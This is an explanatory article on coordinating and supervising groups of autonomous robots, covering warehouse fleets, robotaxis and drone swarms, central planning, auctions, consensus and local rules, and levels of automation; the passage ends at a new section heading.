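# Managing collectives of autonomous robots: coordination, human supervision and responsibility

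## What a robot collective is and what managing one involves

A robot collective is a group of robots that act in a shared space and affect one another's work, even if they have different owners. Examples include wheeled machines carrying shelves across a warehouse, a city's driverless taxis, and military drones searching the same valley. Each robot makes many of its own decisions, such as when to brake or which way to pass an obstacle. People decide what the group is for, and some mix of people and software keeps it working.

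### Robots, fleets, teams and swarms

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles objects or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "without human intervention", based on the machine's current state and what it senses. It classifies a remotely steered manipulator arm as only a "robotic device". By the same reasoning, a drone that a pilot flies manually from take-off to landing is not a robot either.

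"Intended tasks" are tasks that some person intends. A "self-directed" machine likewise chooses how to pursue a goal that people have set. A robotaxi, for example, picks its lane and speed on the way to a destination that a passenger chose. Some theorists reserve the word "autonomy" for machines that generate their own goals, which no one expects a warehouse robot to do.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish two senses of autonomy: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA did not fully use the abilities of its early Mars rovers because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. Instead, a large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They use over-trust for the reverse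 case, in which a machine has more freedom than competence. The distinction matters in practice to the operating company, the organisation that deploys the robots and employs or contracts the people who watch them. Better engineering raises self-sufficiency slowly, whereas a change of rules can increase or reduce self-directedness the same day.

A fleet is a collective run by one organisation, in which each robot mostly does its own job. Two companies' robotaxis on the same street are therefore one collective but two fleets. In a team, robots take different roles in a shared task. In a swarm, robots coordinate largely with one another, and people command them mainly as a group.

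A simple test for telling fleet work from team work comes from Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of human-shaped robots linked by networks. Take one robot away. If the others can still finish their own parts, the robots were only coordinating, as warehouse machines do when one lets another through an aisle. If the work fails, as when two humanoids are lifting a cockpit module and one of them drops out, they were collaborating. (Readers of safety standards should know that ISO uses "collaboration" for something else: a robot and a person working in the same space.)

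Researchers use "swarm" more narrowly than advertisers do. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) defines a swarm as a group of robots that follow local control laws. Each robot reacts to its own state and its near surroundings, including its neighbours, and these reactions together produce the pattern of the whole group. A single member would probably achieve nothing useful alone. A drone light show does not meet this definition if a ground station planned every path beforehand, however many drones it uses. A buyer who is offered a swarm can usefully ask what the drones do when they lose the link to the ground.

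### Five jobs in one word

Managing any of these groups involves five jobs. First, someone sets the goals, including the limits the robots must respect. Second, someone or something decides which robot does what and when. The third job is monitoring the group closely enough to notice trouble. The fourth is intervening to change what the robots do, whether by advice, a new order, a stop command or a person walking up to the machine. Fifth, someone answers for the result, which means explaining it, paying for it and perhaps losing a licence over it. Programs can do much of this work, but, as Bradshaw and colleagues argue, only people bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how much authority a machine gets.

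The traditional role of a robot's operator covers only part of managing a collective. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), the draft of a revised edition, describes the operator as the person who changes parameters and programs and who starts, monitors and stops the robot. Dividing work among forty robots is a separate job, and in a large collective a different person or program does it.

In an Amazon warehouse, the robots' goals come from customer orders, and a central program assigns the tasks needed to meet them, as Amazon Robotics describes in *DeepFleet* (2025). The company is responsible for the whole operation, and technicians maintain the robots. Amazon reports that its highly automated site in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30 per cent more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering.

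A passenger sets the goal of a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In Austin and Atlanta, the service runs through Uber, as Herger notes in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), so there is a second company between the passenger and the fleet. Waymo's staff can give a car remote assistance, which means they advise it or give it permission from afar while the car controls its own movement. Some stuck cars in San Francisco have needed help from police officers or firefighters, according to *Waymo*, published by the Greek news site Liberal.gr, and federal agencies have questioned the company about how its cars behave around school buses.

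The commander of a drone swarm chooses the area and the purpose, and the drones divide the area among themselves by exchanging messages, for instance through an auction or a consensus procedure. One person may monitor the swarm through a few summary figures and redirect it with a single order. The commander and the commander's state are responsible for the consequences.

A San Francisco firefighter who deals with a stalled robotaxi is doing one of the five jobs for a fleet that someone else runs, and nobody at the fire department chose how many cars would be on the road. A company that counts only its own staff can easily miss this work, which is one reason to distrust promises of savings. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) describes as a myth the belief that automation reduces the number of people needed, because introducing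 it gives operators the extra work of monitoring.

Managers of a robot collective are also responsible for more than the robots' output, including the effects on people who work beside them. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) summarises a comparison of Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, which draws partly on records from 2016 to 2019. Robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. The comparison is old and cannot prove that any particular robot hurt anyone, but it suggests that whoever sets the robots' pace also sets that of the people beside them, perhaps unintentionally.

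### Why a group is harder than the same number of single robots

Forty robots in forty separate buildings would need roughly forty times the care of one. In a single building that sum no longer holds.

A supervisor, the person who watches and directs several robots during operation, has limited attention. Kolling and colleagues describe how the supervisor's effort grows with the number of robots, using the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms. If *n* robots work independently and each needs the same care, effort grows in proportion to *n*, written O(*n*). Estimates of fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at a required level of performance, are based on this case. If the supervisor can draw a search region on a map and leave the robots to avoid collisions, one action serves any number of robots, and effort is constant, written O(1). Effort grows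 faster than *n* when the robots depend on one another but cannot coordinate by themselves. For example, when an operator steers several robots to push one box, correcting one robot means correcting others, and the number of pairs that might need reconciling rises from 45 with ten robots to 4,950 with a hundred.

The scheme is an analogy with computing and isn't a sound basis for deciding staffing numbers. Real swarms also move between its classes. A supervisor who has to split a swarm and command the parts separately loses much of the benefit of O(1), possibly when it is most needed.

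Robots also get in each other's way. The engineers behind *DeepFleet* list congestion, traffic waves and deadlocks (robots blocking one another so that none can move) among the effects of hundreds of machines sharing a floor. They express the loss as a share of travel time:

delay share = (*t*_total − *t*_free) / *t*_total

Here *t*_total is the time the robots take, and *t*_free is the time they would take if they could pass through one another. A 100-second trip that would have taken 80 seconds without interference has a delay share of 20 per cent. On a storage floor, stored shelving delays robots by limiting where they can move, whereas on a floor that sorts packages, a rush of parcels for the same few chutes can start a jam. Adding robots to a crowded floor therefore reduces the work each robot does, and past some point it may reduce the total work done.

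Many robots can also fail at once from a common cause. Suppose that each of 100 robots has a one per cent chance of needing help in a given hour. If the causes are unrelated, the supervisor can expect about one call an hour, and the chance of ten or more calls in the same hour is below one in ten million. But a faulty software update or a lost network connection can produce a hundred calls at once, which the supervisor could not predict from the hourly average. Kolling and colleagues count robustness to the failure of individual robots among the advantages of swarms, but this offers less protection against shared failures, because members that run the same program share its faults. Problems can also spread through networks, and Nguyen and colleagues warn of robots acting on stale information and of unsafe learned behaviour spreading across a fleet.

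The hardest problems to trace come from emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from interaction among robots and is not written in any single robot's program. Simple rules are enough to produce it. In a well-known model of animal groups by Iain Couzin and colleagues, each individual moves away from neighbours that are very close, lines up with those somewhat further off, and moves towards those further still. Depending on the sizes of these distance zones and on where the individuals start, the same rules produce a loose cluster, a rotating ring or a column travelling in one direction.

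Warehouse traffic appears to work similarly. For *DeepFleet*, Amazon's engineers trained four models to predict robot movements and tested their one-minute forecasts on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of the training. In predicting the share of time lost to congestion, a model that uses each robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours, was off by 3.4 per cent, while one that treats the whole floor as an image was off by 187 per cent. The comparison is loose because the models differed in size and training data, but it fits the idea that jams build up from encounters between neighbours.

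Emergent behaviour also makes it hard to judge when to intervene. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues review, people watched a simulated swarm settle into one formation and chose when to order it into another. The earliest moment was not always the best, and people struggled to identify the best moment until they had a display informed by the swarm's control algorithm. Supervisors can, however, learn how a swarm will respond, at least in simulation. In another example from the review, people choosing between two commands for a swarm improved from about 60 to 80 per cent correct over 50 trials.

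### From one supervised machine to a million

At first, it took several people to manage one robot. Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and a computer steers from moment to moment, which suits machines too far away to steer by hand. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan described levels of automation for such arrangements, and designers have argued about them since.

Robot teams became a research field in the 1990s, when Gregory Dudek, Y. Uny Cao and their colleagues classified them by size, communication and group architecture. At first, the terms "swarm" and "multi-robot system" were interchangeable. Swarm research later diverged, drawing on ant trails and on Craig Reynolds's computer-animated birds, which flocked by following three simple rules. By 2015, experimenters had worked with groups of 56, 100 and 112 robots, but a survey that year by Kolling and colleagues found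 that most swarms were still confined to laboratories and simulations.

Industry had meanwhile used central programs and simplified the robots' surroundings. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of shelf-carrying robots (Infobae, *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos*, 2026). Many of Amazon's mobile robots still work in areas closed to staff, which avoids most of the difficulty of operating around people. A later model, Proteus, moves among them. In June 2026 Amazon showed a new version of Proteus that takes instructions in ordinary language. Scott Dresser of Amazon Robotics says the system works out priority, route and timing itself, according to the German investor article *Amazon Aktie*. If this holds up in daily use, part of the job of dividing the work will have shifted again, this time to that system.

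Military use of swarms began with demonstrations. In a 2016 test, the US Defense Department released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets. Press accounts described an Israeli operation over Gaza in 2021 as the first use of a drone swarm in combat. Such accounts rarely show how much the drones coordinated with one another, and there is no public count of military swarms comparable to the commercial figures.

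Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025, across more than 300 sites, and the figure was still "more than a million" in October 2026. But *DeepFleet*, a paper the company's engineers published in August 2025, puts the number deployed at "hundreds of thousands". The larger figure might include retired machines or use a broader definition of a robot. For a supervisor, a million robots are not one collective, because each site has about 3,300 on average and a jam at one site does not delay shelves at another. Amazon's claim that its DeepFleet software cuts robot travel time by 10 per cent should also be read with caution, because the paper tests how well the models predict traffic and lists rerouting and rescheduling as future uses.

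Waymo had about 3,000 cars in late 2025, according to its filings with the US road-safety regulator. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 by October 2026. Here too, the local count is a better guide to the work of managing the fleet. Herger cites a Bloomberg breakdown of over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver. State regulators' data are firmer than any of these estimates. Hubbard reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) that they show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and that nearly half the miles driven had no passenger aboard. An empty car still takes up road space and can get stuck. Unnamed people told the news outlet Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

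## Choosing how the machines coordinate

A coordination structure determines which machine or person decides what the robots do together. It affects how much the robots have to communicate, what happens when a radio link drops, and where a supervisor can usefully give an order. Changing it later is expensive because the robots' software, the network and the supervisors' screens all depend on it.

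Most collectives coordinate through a central planner, a hierarchy, an auction, consensus among neighbours, simple local rules, or a mixture of these. With each structure in that list, the robots generally depend less on any one computer than with the one before it, and a supervisor has less control over what an individual robot does.

### Central planning

Under central planning, one program tracks the whole site and sends every robot its orders. *DeepFleet* describes an Amazon warehouse floor as a network of marked places joined by permitted moves. At any moment, each robot has a place, a heading, a destination and perhaps a load. It can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

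The planner has to decide which robot fetches which shelf and find routes that never put two robots in the same place at once. Computer scientists call the routing problem multi-agent pathfinding. It is hard because every route depends on the others. If each robot can wait or move to one of four neighbouring places, ten robots have 5¹⁰ possible joint moves at every step, or nearly ten million. With hundreds of robots, no computer could check every combination, so planners use methods that don't need to.

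Conflict-based search, one of the methods that *DeepFleet* lists, first plans each robot's shortest route without considering the others, then looks for a collision. Suppose two robots with six-step routes would both reach a crossing at step three. The program makes two copies of the plan, bars a different robot from the crossing at step three in each, and finds that robot a new route. Either way, one robot waits for a step, and the total rises from 12 steps to 13. The program always continues with the copy that has the lowest total, so the first one it finds without collisions has the lowest total possible. However, the number of copies can double with each separate conflict, so twenty conflicts can produce 2²⁰ copies, which is more than a million.

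Prioritised planning is much quicker. The program plans one robot at a time, and each new route has to avoid the earlier ones, so the order matters. If the first robot's route ends at the mouth of a dead-end aisle, a second robot inside the aisle has no way out, although planning the second robot first would have worked. Another method, priority inheritance, plans only one step ahead. A robot that blocks a higher-priority one temporarily inherits its priority and can make others move out of its way in turn.

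According to *DeepFleet*, such methods often do well with simplified robots but struggle at scale when they must account for the physical limits of real ones. Some recent planners therefore use a trained model to guide the search towards promising moves, which speeds up the search and improves the routes.

Real robots also run early or late, so the system has to prevent collisions while they drive. In the simulation that Amazon's engineers built to test their models, a robot reserves the places it is about to cross and waits if another robot already holds one. This rule prevents crashes but can produce a deadlock, for example when four robots driving round the same block each hold one corner and wait for the next.

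Amazon is interested in forecasting robot traffic because computing time is short. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that the warehouse software already spends all its available time improving its plans. Simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take far too much additional computing power. A trained model can estimate with less computation where a jam is likely to form, and the planner could then send robots another way.

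Amazon's own figure for DeepFleet is a 10 per cent cut in travel time, which it announced in June 2025, partly in the future tense. An Amazon Science article instead gives 10 per cent as the increase in the efficiency of robot deployments. The article says the models can already help to assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but ends by calling task assignment a longer-term goal, with congestion forecasts coming first. Neither account gives a baseline, a list of sites or a method of measurement.

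A warehouse manager who is offered a similar gain can at least check whether it is possible from the delay share, the share of travel time that robots lose to one another. Better traffic management cannot save more time than that. If 20 seconds of a 100-second trip are delay, cutting the trip to 90 seconds requires removing half of the delay. If only 6 seconds are delay, better traffic management cannot save 10 seconds, because the trip would take 94 seconds on an empty floor. The other 4 seconds would have to come from shorter trips, for instance by sending a robot that is already nearby.

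Zitouni notes in *Towards a formal analysis of the multi-robot task allocation problem* that central planning can overload the central machine with messages, and that the whole system fails if this machine does. A backup computer helps with hardware faults, but if it runs the same software, it will have the same bugs. The planner's data about the site can also be wrong. If a parcel falls in an aisle and no sensor reports it, the planner will keep sending robots there.

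In return, central planning gives the operating company better plans that it can inspect. Mahato, Saha and colleagues say in *Consensus-based Fast and Energy-Efficient Multi-Robot Task Allocation* that central infrastructure can guarantee an optimal allocation of tasks, while in search and rescue or war, robots often have to share out new tasks among themselves. The guarantee covers only which robot does which job. On a crowded floor, the planner usually has to accept routes that are good but not optimal.

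A supervisor gives commands to the planner and only rarely to individual robots. To close an aisle, for example, the supervisor removes the moves that lead into it, and the planner reroutes every robot that would have used them. A single command can also raise the priority of an order or stop every robot on the floor. But closing the wrong aisle can push hundreds of robots into the neighbouring ones, which is a good reason to ask a supplier whether the system can show the expected traffic before it carries out such a command.

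### Hierarchy

A hierarchy divides the planning among several levels. The robots form groups, each led by a machine or a person. Goals pass down from the top, and summaries pass back up.

Giving each group of robots a leader greatly reduces the amount of checking. If a hundred robots work in ten groups of ten, each leader has to check only 45 pairs of robots for conflicts, which makes 450 pairs in total instead of 4,950. The other 4,500 pairs are robots in different groups, and no group leader is watching them. If the groups work in separate areas, most of these pairs will never meet, and trouble is likely mainly at the boundaries. If the groups share the same corridors, most of the possible conflicts go unchecked.

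Dividing robots into groups also wastes some of them. One group may have three idle robots while its neighbour is falling behind, and nobody will move them unless the summaries show the imbalance. A summary that counts eight of ten robots as available does not show that the two missing ones carried the only thermal cameras. When a leader fails, nothing directs its group, so every group needs a successor that the other robots already recognise.

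*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered system for exploring rough ground in which a person can give orders at any level. In a field experiment that imitated prospecting on the Moon, one operator used it to supervise five robots: three scouts, which explored, and two "scientists", which carried measuring instruments. Geologists at a second workstation chose the exact points to measure. At mission level, the operator adds objectives or changes their priority, which affects the whole team. At task level, the operator redirects one robot, for instance by sending it to a particular spot. At driver level, the operator steers the robot or its arm by hand.

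Orders from different levels can contradict each other, so a hierarchy needs a rule for which order takes priority. In MOSAIC, manual steering does, and each robot's program checks whether someone is steering it before it looks for a new objective. This makes sense when a robot is stuck on a slope and the operator can see why. But a robot can then drop out of the team's plan whenever somebody takes the controls, and the software has to release that robot's unfinished work to the others.

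### Auctions

In an auction, each robot calculates a score for how well suited it is to a task and submits that score as its bid. The robot with the best bid gets the task. The usual procedure comes from the Contract Net, which Smith developed for groups of computers working on one problem and demonstrated with a network of sensors in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980).

The machine that has a task to give away, called the manager, begins by broadcasting an announcement that describes the task. *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) explains that the announcement keeps messages short by summarizing the task briefly and specifying what a bid should include, so that bidders send only the relevant facts about themselves. The announcement can also set a deadline.

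Each machine then decides for itself whether it can do the task and whether to bid, as Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe in their lecture slides. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to one machine, which becomes the contractor. If the contractor breaks down, the manager can announce the task again.

The manager needs a time limit after which it re-auctions a silent drone's job. No limit is ideal, because the drone may have crashed or may be working normally behind a hill. A two-minute limit delays the job by two minutes if the drone has crashed, but with a five-second limit, two drones will often do the same job.

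Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, points out that the standard protocol does not specify how much to bid. A simple answer is the marginal cost, which is the cost of everything the robot would then have to do minus the cost of what it already has to do:

bid = *c*(existing tasks + new task) − *c*(existing tasks)

If one more collection would lengthen a robot's round from 60 seconds to 70, the robot should bid 10. An idle robot on the far side of the building might have to bid 40. The busy robot therefore gets the task, which saves travel, but the work would finish sooner if the idle robot took it.

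#### Which problems suit an auction

Auctions are one way to share out tasks, but some problems have a better one. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) classify these problems by whether each robot can do one task at a time or several, whether each task needs one robot or several, and whether the robots need assignments only for the present or a schedule for the future.

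In the easiest combination, each robot does one task, each task needs one robot, and the plan covers only the present. A computer can then find the best assignment quickly, even for a large group. Finding the best schedule, or the best teams for tasks that need several robots, is far harder because the number of possibilities grows so fast that exact methods soon become impractical. Oberacker and colleagues rejected optimisation for MOSAIC because it becomes infeasible as the number of robots and targets grows. Their objection is fair for a mission in which robots plan several stops ahead and keep discovering new targets, but it is weak for simple one-to-one matching, such as assigning 200 idle taxis to 200 waiting passengers.

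According to *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, the classification also leaves out tasks whose values or constraints depend on one another, since it was meant for independent tasks. For example, searching a room is worth nothing until another robot has opened the door, and a bid for the search alone cannot reflect that dependence.

#### What an auction can lose

Suppose that two robots have to share out two tasks, one each, and that they value them as follows:

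| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Robot 2 | 9 | 0 |

The highest bid is robot 1's 10 for task A. If the auction awards that task first, robot 2 gets task B, which it values at 0, and the total is 10. The best assignment gives B to robot 1 and A to robot 2, for a total of 18. The auction therefore loses nearly half of what the group could have achieved, even though each award looked reasonable.

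Awarding the highest bid first always achieves at least half of the best total, as long as no value is negative. Each award can block at most two pairings from the best assignment, one with the same robot and one with the same task. Neither can be worth more than the award, because a higher bid would have been awarded first. If robot 1 had valued B at 10 and robot 2 had valued A at 10, an unlucky tie-break would have produced 10 out of 20, exactly half.

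For a problem this simple, the remedy is to collect all the bids before awarding anything, then calculate the best assignment. This requires some machine to receive every bid, and the robots have to wait for the slowest bidder.

#### The bundle algorithm

The Contract Net needs a manager for each task. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) removes the manager with the consensus-based bundle algorithm. The robots repeat its two phases until nothing changes.

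In the first phase, each robot builds a bundle of tasks. It takes the task with the highest value, then the one that adds most given the first, and so on until it has no room for more. It bids only on tasks for which it can beat the highest bid it knows of. In the second phase, neighbouring robots exchange lists of the highest known bid for each task and who made it. If a robot learns of a better bid for one of its tasks, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because the values of the later tasks depended on it doing the earlier one. For example, a drone may have bid high for a field because it was already planning to survey a distant field next to it. If another drone takes over the distant field, the first drone would have to make the trip for the adjacent field alone.

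The algorithm guarantees at least 50 per cent of the best possible total only under certain conditions. The main one is diminishing marginal gain, which means that adding other tasks to a robot's bundle must never make a given task more valuable. Surveying overlapping areas meets this condition, since the second survey adds less than the first. Finding a casualty and then delivering a medical kit breaks it, because the delivery has value only after the casualty is found. The robots also need accurate information about the situation and a network that connects them for long enough to finish the exchange.

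Choi and colleagues showed that robots with different information can still agree on an assignment without conflicts, though it may be a worse one. But if the network splits in two, the two halves can assign the same task to different robots. Simulations have reached over 90 per cent of the best total, so the guaranteed minimum describes a bad case. An operating company should still run its own tasks through a simulator, particularly if some tasks depend on others.

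#### Whoever sets the values steers the group

In the example with two robots, an engineer could correct the result without giving either robot an order. If the engineer lowers robot 1's stated value for task A from 10 to 8, the two highest bids are robot 1's 9 for B and robot 2's 9 for A. Each robot wins that task, and the group achieves 18 by the original values. Changing one number redirects both robots, and someone with bad intentions or a poor understanding of the job could do it just as easily.

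MOSAIC shows what such numbers look like in practice. Its robots claim objectives from a shared list, and each robot *r* calculates a utility for each objective *p* from its present or expected state *s*:

*u*_r(*s*, *p*) = Σ *w*_f × *f*(*s*, *p*)

Each *f* is a feature, such as the type of objective, the length of the path or the battery charge needed, and each *w*_f is a weight between −1 and 1. Before the mission, the operators set the reward for every type of objective and every robot. They can also set the weights. A robot drops any objective for which a teammate has registered a higher utility. Utilities for later stops count for less, so a robot doesn't keep its teammates from an objective it would reach only much later.

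Changing the weight on distance can change where a robot goes. Suppose a rock 200 metres away carries a reward of 100 and a patch of ground 20 metres away carries a reward of 50. With a weight of −0.1 per metre, the rock scores 80 and the ground 48, so the robot goes to the rock. With a weight of −0.5, the rock scores 0 and the ground 40, so it goes to the ground. An operator who makes this change to save batteries is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, to leave distant rocks unexamined.

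What the values leave out also affects how a group behaves. Oberacker and colleagues chose features that favour quick completion by a suitable robot, and left out an objective's scientific value because it was too complex to calculate. People made that judgement instead, and could add, remove or reassign objectives during the mission. In the field experiment, one robot failed completely and the team still finished 82.3 per cent of its assigned tasks. This is consistent with the idea that reassigning work makes a team robust, but Oberacker and colleagues did not compare the team with one that used another structure.

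A supervisor of an auction can post a task, withdraw it, reserve it for a particular robot or change the values. Changing the values is the most powerful of these actions and leaves the least obvious trace. Companies would benefit from recording who made each change and when, as they would for a direct order.

### Consensus among neighbours

Sometimes the robots don't need to divide anything. They need to agree on a number, such as a heading, a speed or a meeting point. In a consensus procedure each robot repeatedly moves its own value towards those of its neighbours:

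*x*_i ← *x*_i + ε Σ(*x*_j − *x*_i)

Here *x*_i is robot *i*'s value, the sum is over the neighbours *j* that robot *i* can communicate with, and ε is the step size. All robots update at the same time.

For example, three robots in a line hold the values 0, 3 and 12, and ε = 1/3. Robots 1 and 3, at the ends, communicate only with robot 2. In the first step, robot 1 moves to 0 + (3 − 0)/3 = 1, robot 2 moves to 3 + [(0 − 3) + (12 − 3)]/3 = 5, and robot 3 moves to 12 + (3 − 12)/3 = 9. After the second step the values are about 2.3, 5 and 7.7. They converge to 5, the average of the starting values, although no robot calculates the average and robots 1 and 3 never exchange a message. By the eleventh step all three values are within 0.1 of 5.

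The exchanges preserve the average because whatever one robot adds, its neighbour subtracts. A single lost message breaks this symmetry. If robot 3 misses robot 2's value in the first step, it stays at 12 and the group has 1, 5 and 12. From then on the robots converge to 6, and they cannot detect the error from their later messages. A small error like this is harmless when the robots are choosing a meeting point, but it could matter a good deal if they are estimating how much fuel the group has left.

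A link that works in only one direction does more damage. If robot 3 can send but not receive, it stays at 12 and the other two converge to 12. A faulty robot that keeps sending the same number has the same effect. So does a supervisor who holds one robot's value constant. This is the simplest way to give a consensus group an order, because the supervisor needs to reach only one robot. The group has no built-in way to distinguish such an order from a fault.

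The step size also matters. With ε = 1, the same three robots go from 0, 3 and 12 to 3, 9 and 3, then to 9, −3 and 9, and then to −3, 21 and −3. The average stays at 5, but the robots swing further and further from it. Keeping ε below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any robot has, here 1/2, is safe.

How fast the robots agree depends more on the shape of the network than on the number of robots. In the line of three, six steps reduce the disagreement to less than a tenth of its initial value. In a line of 100 with the same ε, that takes about 7,000 steps in the slowest case, or nearly 12 minutes at ten messages a second. If all 100 could communicate with one another, they could agree in a single step. Consensus therefore suits a cluster of drones above a field better than a convoy on a narrow road.

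Researchers have proved guarantees for such procedures. In one result that Kolling and colleagues review, robots that exchange their positions with neighbours converge on a common point even while the links between them change. The proof assumes there are no obstacles. Later researchers replaced the exact positions with readings from a crude sensor that detects only whether another robot is somewhere ahead.

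Averaging also requires values whose average is itself a sensible choice. If two drones approach a tower, one set to pass on the left (−1) and the other on the right (+1), their average is 0, which takes both into the tower. For choices like this, the group needs a vote, an auction or a fixed convention.

### Simple local rules

Robots can also coordinate without agreeing on anything. Craig Reynolds's animated birds flocked by three rules: keep away from neighbours that are too close, match the neighbours' speed and direction, and move towards the centre of the neighbours. At each moment a program adds the three adjustments together:

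change in velocity = *a* × separation + *b* × alignment + *c* × cohesion

The alignment rule is much like the consensus update, applied to velocity. The other two rules control spacing. In one simple version, the pull towards a neighbour at distance *d* equals *c* × *d*, and the push away from it equals *a*/*d*. They balance at *d* = √(*a*/*c*), so making *a* four times as large doubles the spacing between two robots.

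A single rule can be enough to coordinate a group of robots. Kolling and colleagues describe a method for covering an area with sensors in which each robot moves away from obstacles and other robots, so the group spreads out. The robots need no map or plan and only have to sense what is near them. Each additional robot runs the same program, and when one fails, the others move into the gap.

In the simplest form of coordination, the robots don't communicate and rely on local sensing instead. *Analysis of dynamic task allocation in multi-robot systems* calls this approach attractive because it is robust and works for groups of any size, but hard to design because engineers lack the tools to predict the effects of the robots' rules. This difficulty arises even in small experiments. In one reported by Kolling and colleagues, researchers used simulated evolution to produce control programs for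 small robots, rewarding programs that brought the group closer together. This produced two quite different behaviours, one in which the robots gathered in several stationary clusters and another in which they formed a single cluster that kept moving. Neither behaviour would work if the robots had to assemble at a charging station.

Local rules can also waste effort where the robots' paths meet. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz quote earlier work on a standard research task in which robots search for small discs and carry them to a home area. Each robot follows its rules correctly, but many try to enter the same space there, and a central planner would have made some of them queue.

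A queue can itself be a local rule. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), an article from The Economist published in The Straits Times, each Russian V2U attack drone in a group has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order. A red drone might attack the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. The article gives no source for this description, so it is best treated as an illustration of how such a rule works.

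The drones need no radio for this, which is valuable where an enemy is jamming signals. But the rule works only if each drone can see the one ahead. According to the article, a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may take a target ahead of its turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same. Suppose red, orange, yellow and green drones are approaching four targets, and smoke hides the red drone from the orange one. The orange drone might move up to the first target, the yellow one to the second and the green one to the third. The first target then gets two drones and the fourth gets none, although only one drone lost its view and none malfunctioned.

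Radio messages would let the drones correct the order, but the drones would then depend on the radio. The head of Auterion, an American company, told The Economist that drones using its Nemyx software communicate with each other, and if one is lost, another takes over its target. The Straits Times cites Ukrainian analysts who think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks are hard to expand.

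A supervisor has few ways to command a group that follows local rules. One is to broadcast new settings to every robot, such as a wider spacing. Another, which Kolling and colleagues describe, is to control a few special members. In experiments with the animal-group model that produces clusters, rings and columns, researchers added leaders that the others follow and predators that they avoid, and an operator used these to change the group's formation or direction. Commanding one ordinary robot has little effect, because its neighbours soon pull it back into the pattern. Engineers can sometimes prove in advance whether a given kind of human input could produce the desired result, which is worth doing before promising a customer that the swarm will respond to commands.

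### Combining structures and choosing among them

Few collectives need to coordinate everything in the same way. The bundle algorithm combines an auction with a form of consensus, and MOSAIC keeps its list of objectives on a central computer while the robots calculate their own utilities. A delivery company could plan its drones' routes centrally but leave collision avoidance in the last few metres to a local rule, because a drone can react faster than it can exchange messages with headquarters. Some researchers have proposed language models as planners for robot teams, but Oberacker and colleagues ruled them out for their own mission because the models need a continuous connection to outside computers.

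Choosing a structure for each decision is therefore more useful than choosing one for the whole collective. A central planner suits decisions that affect many robots and can wait a few seconds, but when a decision concerns two robots and cannot wait, those two should make it.

Every structure that relies on messages also needs a rule for what the machines do when messages stop arriving. A warehouse robot can usually stand still, but a drone cannot stop in midair, so it needs a rule it can follow on its own, such as climbing to a height reserved for it and flying home. Supervisors should know this rule as well as the normal one, because it is the only one in force during a network failure.

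The table gives starting points. Its group sizes are rough because the site's layout and the available computing power matter as much as the number of robots.

| Structure | Group size | Communication | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Up to a few thousand robots on one site | Reliable links between every robot and one computer | High: people can inspect the plan before the robots move |
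| Hierarchy | Large groups that divide naturally by area or role | Reliable links within each group; occasional contact between levels is enough | High within a group, lower where groups meet |
| Auction | Tens of robots, or more if only nearby ones bid | Short exchanges with gaps between them; lost messages cause duplicated or missed tasks | Moderate: the bids explain each award, but the overall result can surprise |
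| Consensus among neighbours | Small groups, or larger ones in which each robot has many links | Frequent two-way messages between neighbours | High for the agreed value while all links work, low if the group splits |
| Simple local rules | Hundreds of similar robots or more | Often none, if the robots can sense their neighbours | Low for any one robot; simulation can show the usual pattern of the group |

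## Deciding which decisions people keep

Whatever structure the machines use to coordinate, the operating company still has to settle which decisions people make. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten levels between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the scale its best-known wording in 2000. In brief, the levels are:

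| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: a person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if it decides to |
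| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to people |

### A level for each function

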